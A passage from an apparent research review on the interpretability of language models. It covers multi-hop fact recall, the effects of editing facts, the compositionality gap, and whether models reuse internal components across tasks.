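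A model that answers with the bridge entity may still have done the second lookup, but ranked the right answer slightly lower. He and colleagues tested this by editing first-hop facts and then removing the bridge entity from the possible answers. After an edit in layer 5, 30% of the answers that were correct with the bridge entity removed had been wrong before the removal. The figure was 56% after the six-layer edit and only 3% for unedited GPT-J. So editing itself can cause many such errors, and in some of them the model already ranked the right answer just below the bridge entity.

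### Did behavioural gaps predict any of this?

On the whole, performance did not match internal structure. GPT-2 Medium did poorly on the colour task, although that task used most of the same attention heads as one it performed perfectly. Nearly all of Lepori and colleagues' networks solved their tasks, but only some kept the parts separate. The three models in the neuron study had similar gaps, but they differed in how many non-overlapping groups of neurons could each reverse an answer. Such groups existed in 3 of 10 chains for one model and 7 of 8 for another.

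The compositionality gap also counts different kinds of failure equally. Yao and colleagues divided Llama 3 8B's failures on unedited facts by whether the model ever combined the same bridge entity with the same second fact in a question that started from another subject. They could read the bridge entity at the end of the failed question in 60% of cases where it had, compared with 18% where it never had.

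More controlled behavioural tests do better. Christensen and colleagues chose their models with one such test, checking which could still write a program without access to its description. In their artificial setting, the transformer that failed this test was also the one whose stored state they could not usefully change. They didn't examine enough language models to show how well the test predicts reuse in general.

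### Choosing between building blocks and single behaviours

Merullo and colleagues describe the worst case for research on general building blocks, in which a model handles every task in its own way. Explaining the tasks one by one would then leave us no better off than having the whole model. The size of a model's compositionality gap is a poor guide to whether the model works this way.

The evidence that different tasks share a stored operation varies with the kind of operation. It is strongest for copying a word from the prompt and for representing what a program should compute. It is weaker for recalling facts, where a lookup that works on a named subject often fails when the subject isn't named. A researcher who wants general building blocks could start with one of the first two operations and include a second task from the beginning. The researcher should settle on the components using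 the first task before testing them on the second, and use a third, unrelated task as a control.

Studying one behaviour is reasonable when that behaviour matters in itself, and it can also be a first step towards more general findings. Merullo and colleagues could repair the colour task only because other researchers had already worked out the names task in detail. Their example also suggests how to investigate a model that can do both parts of a task but fails at the whole. Researchers can test directly whether a component already known from another task is present but receiving the wrong signal.
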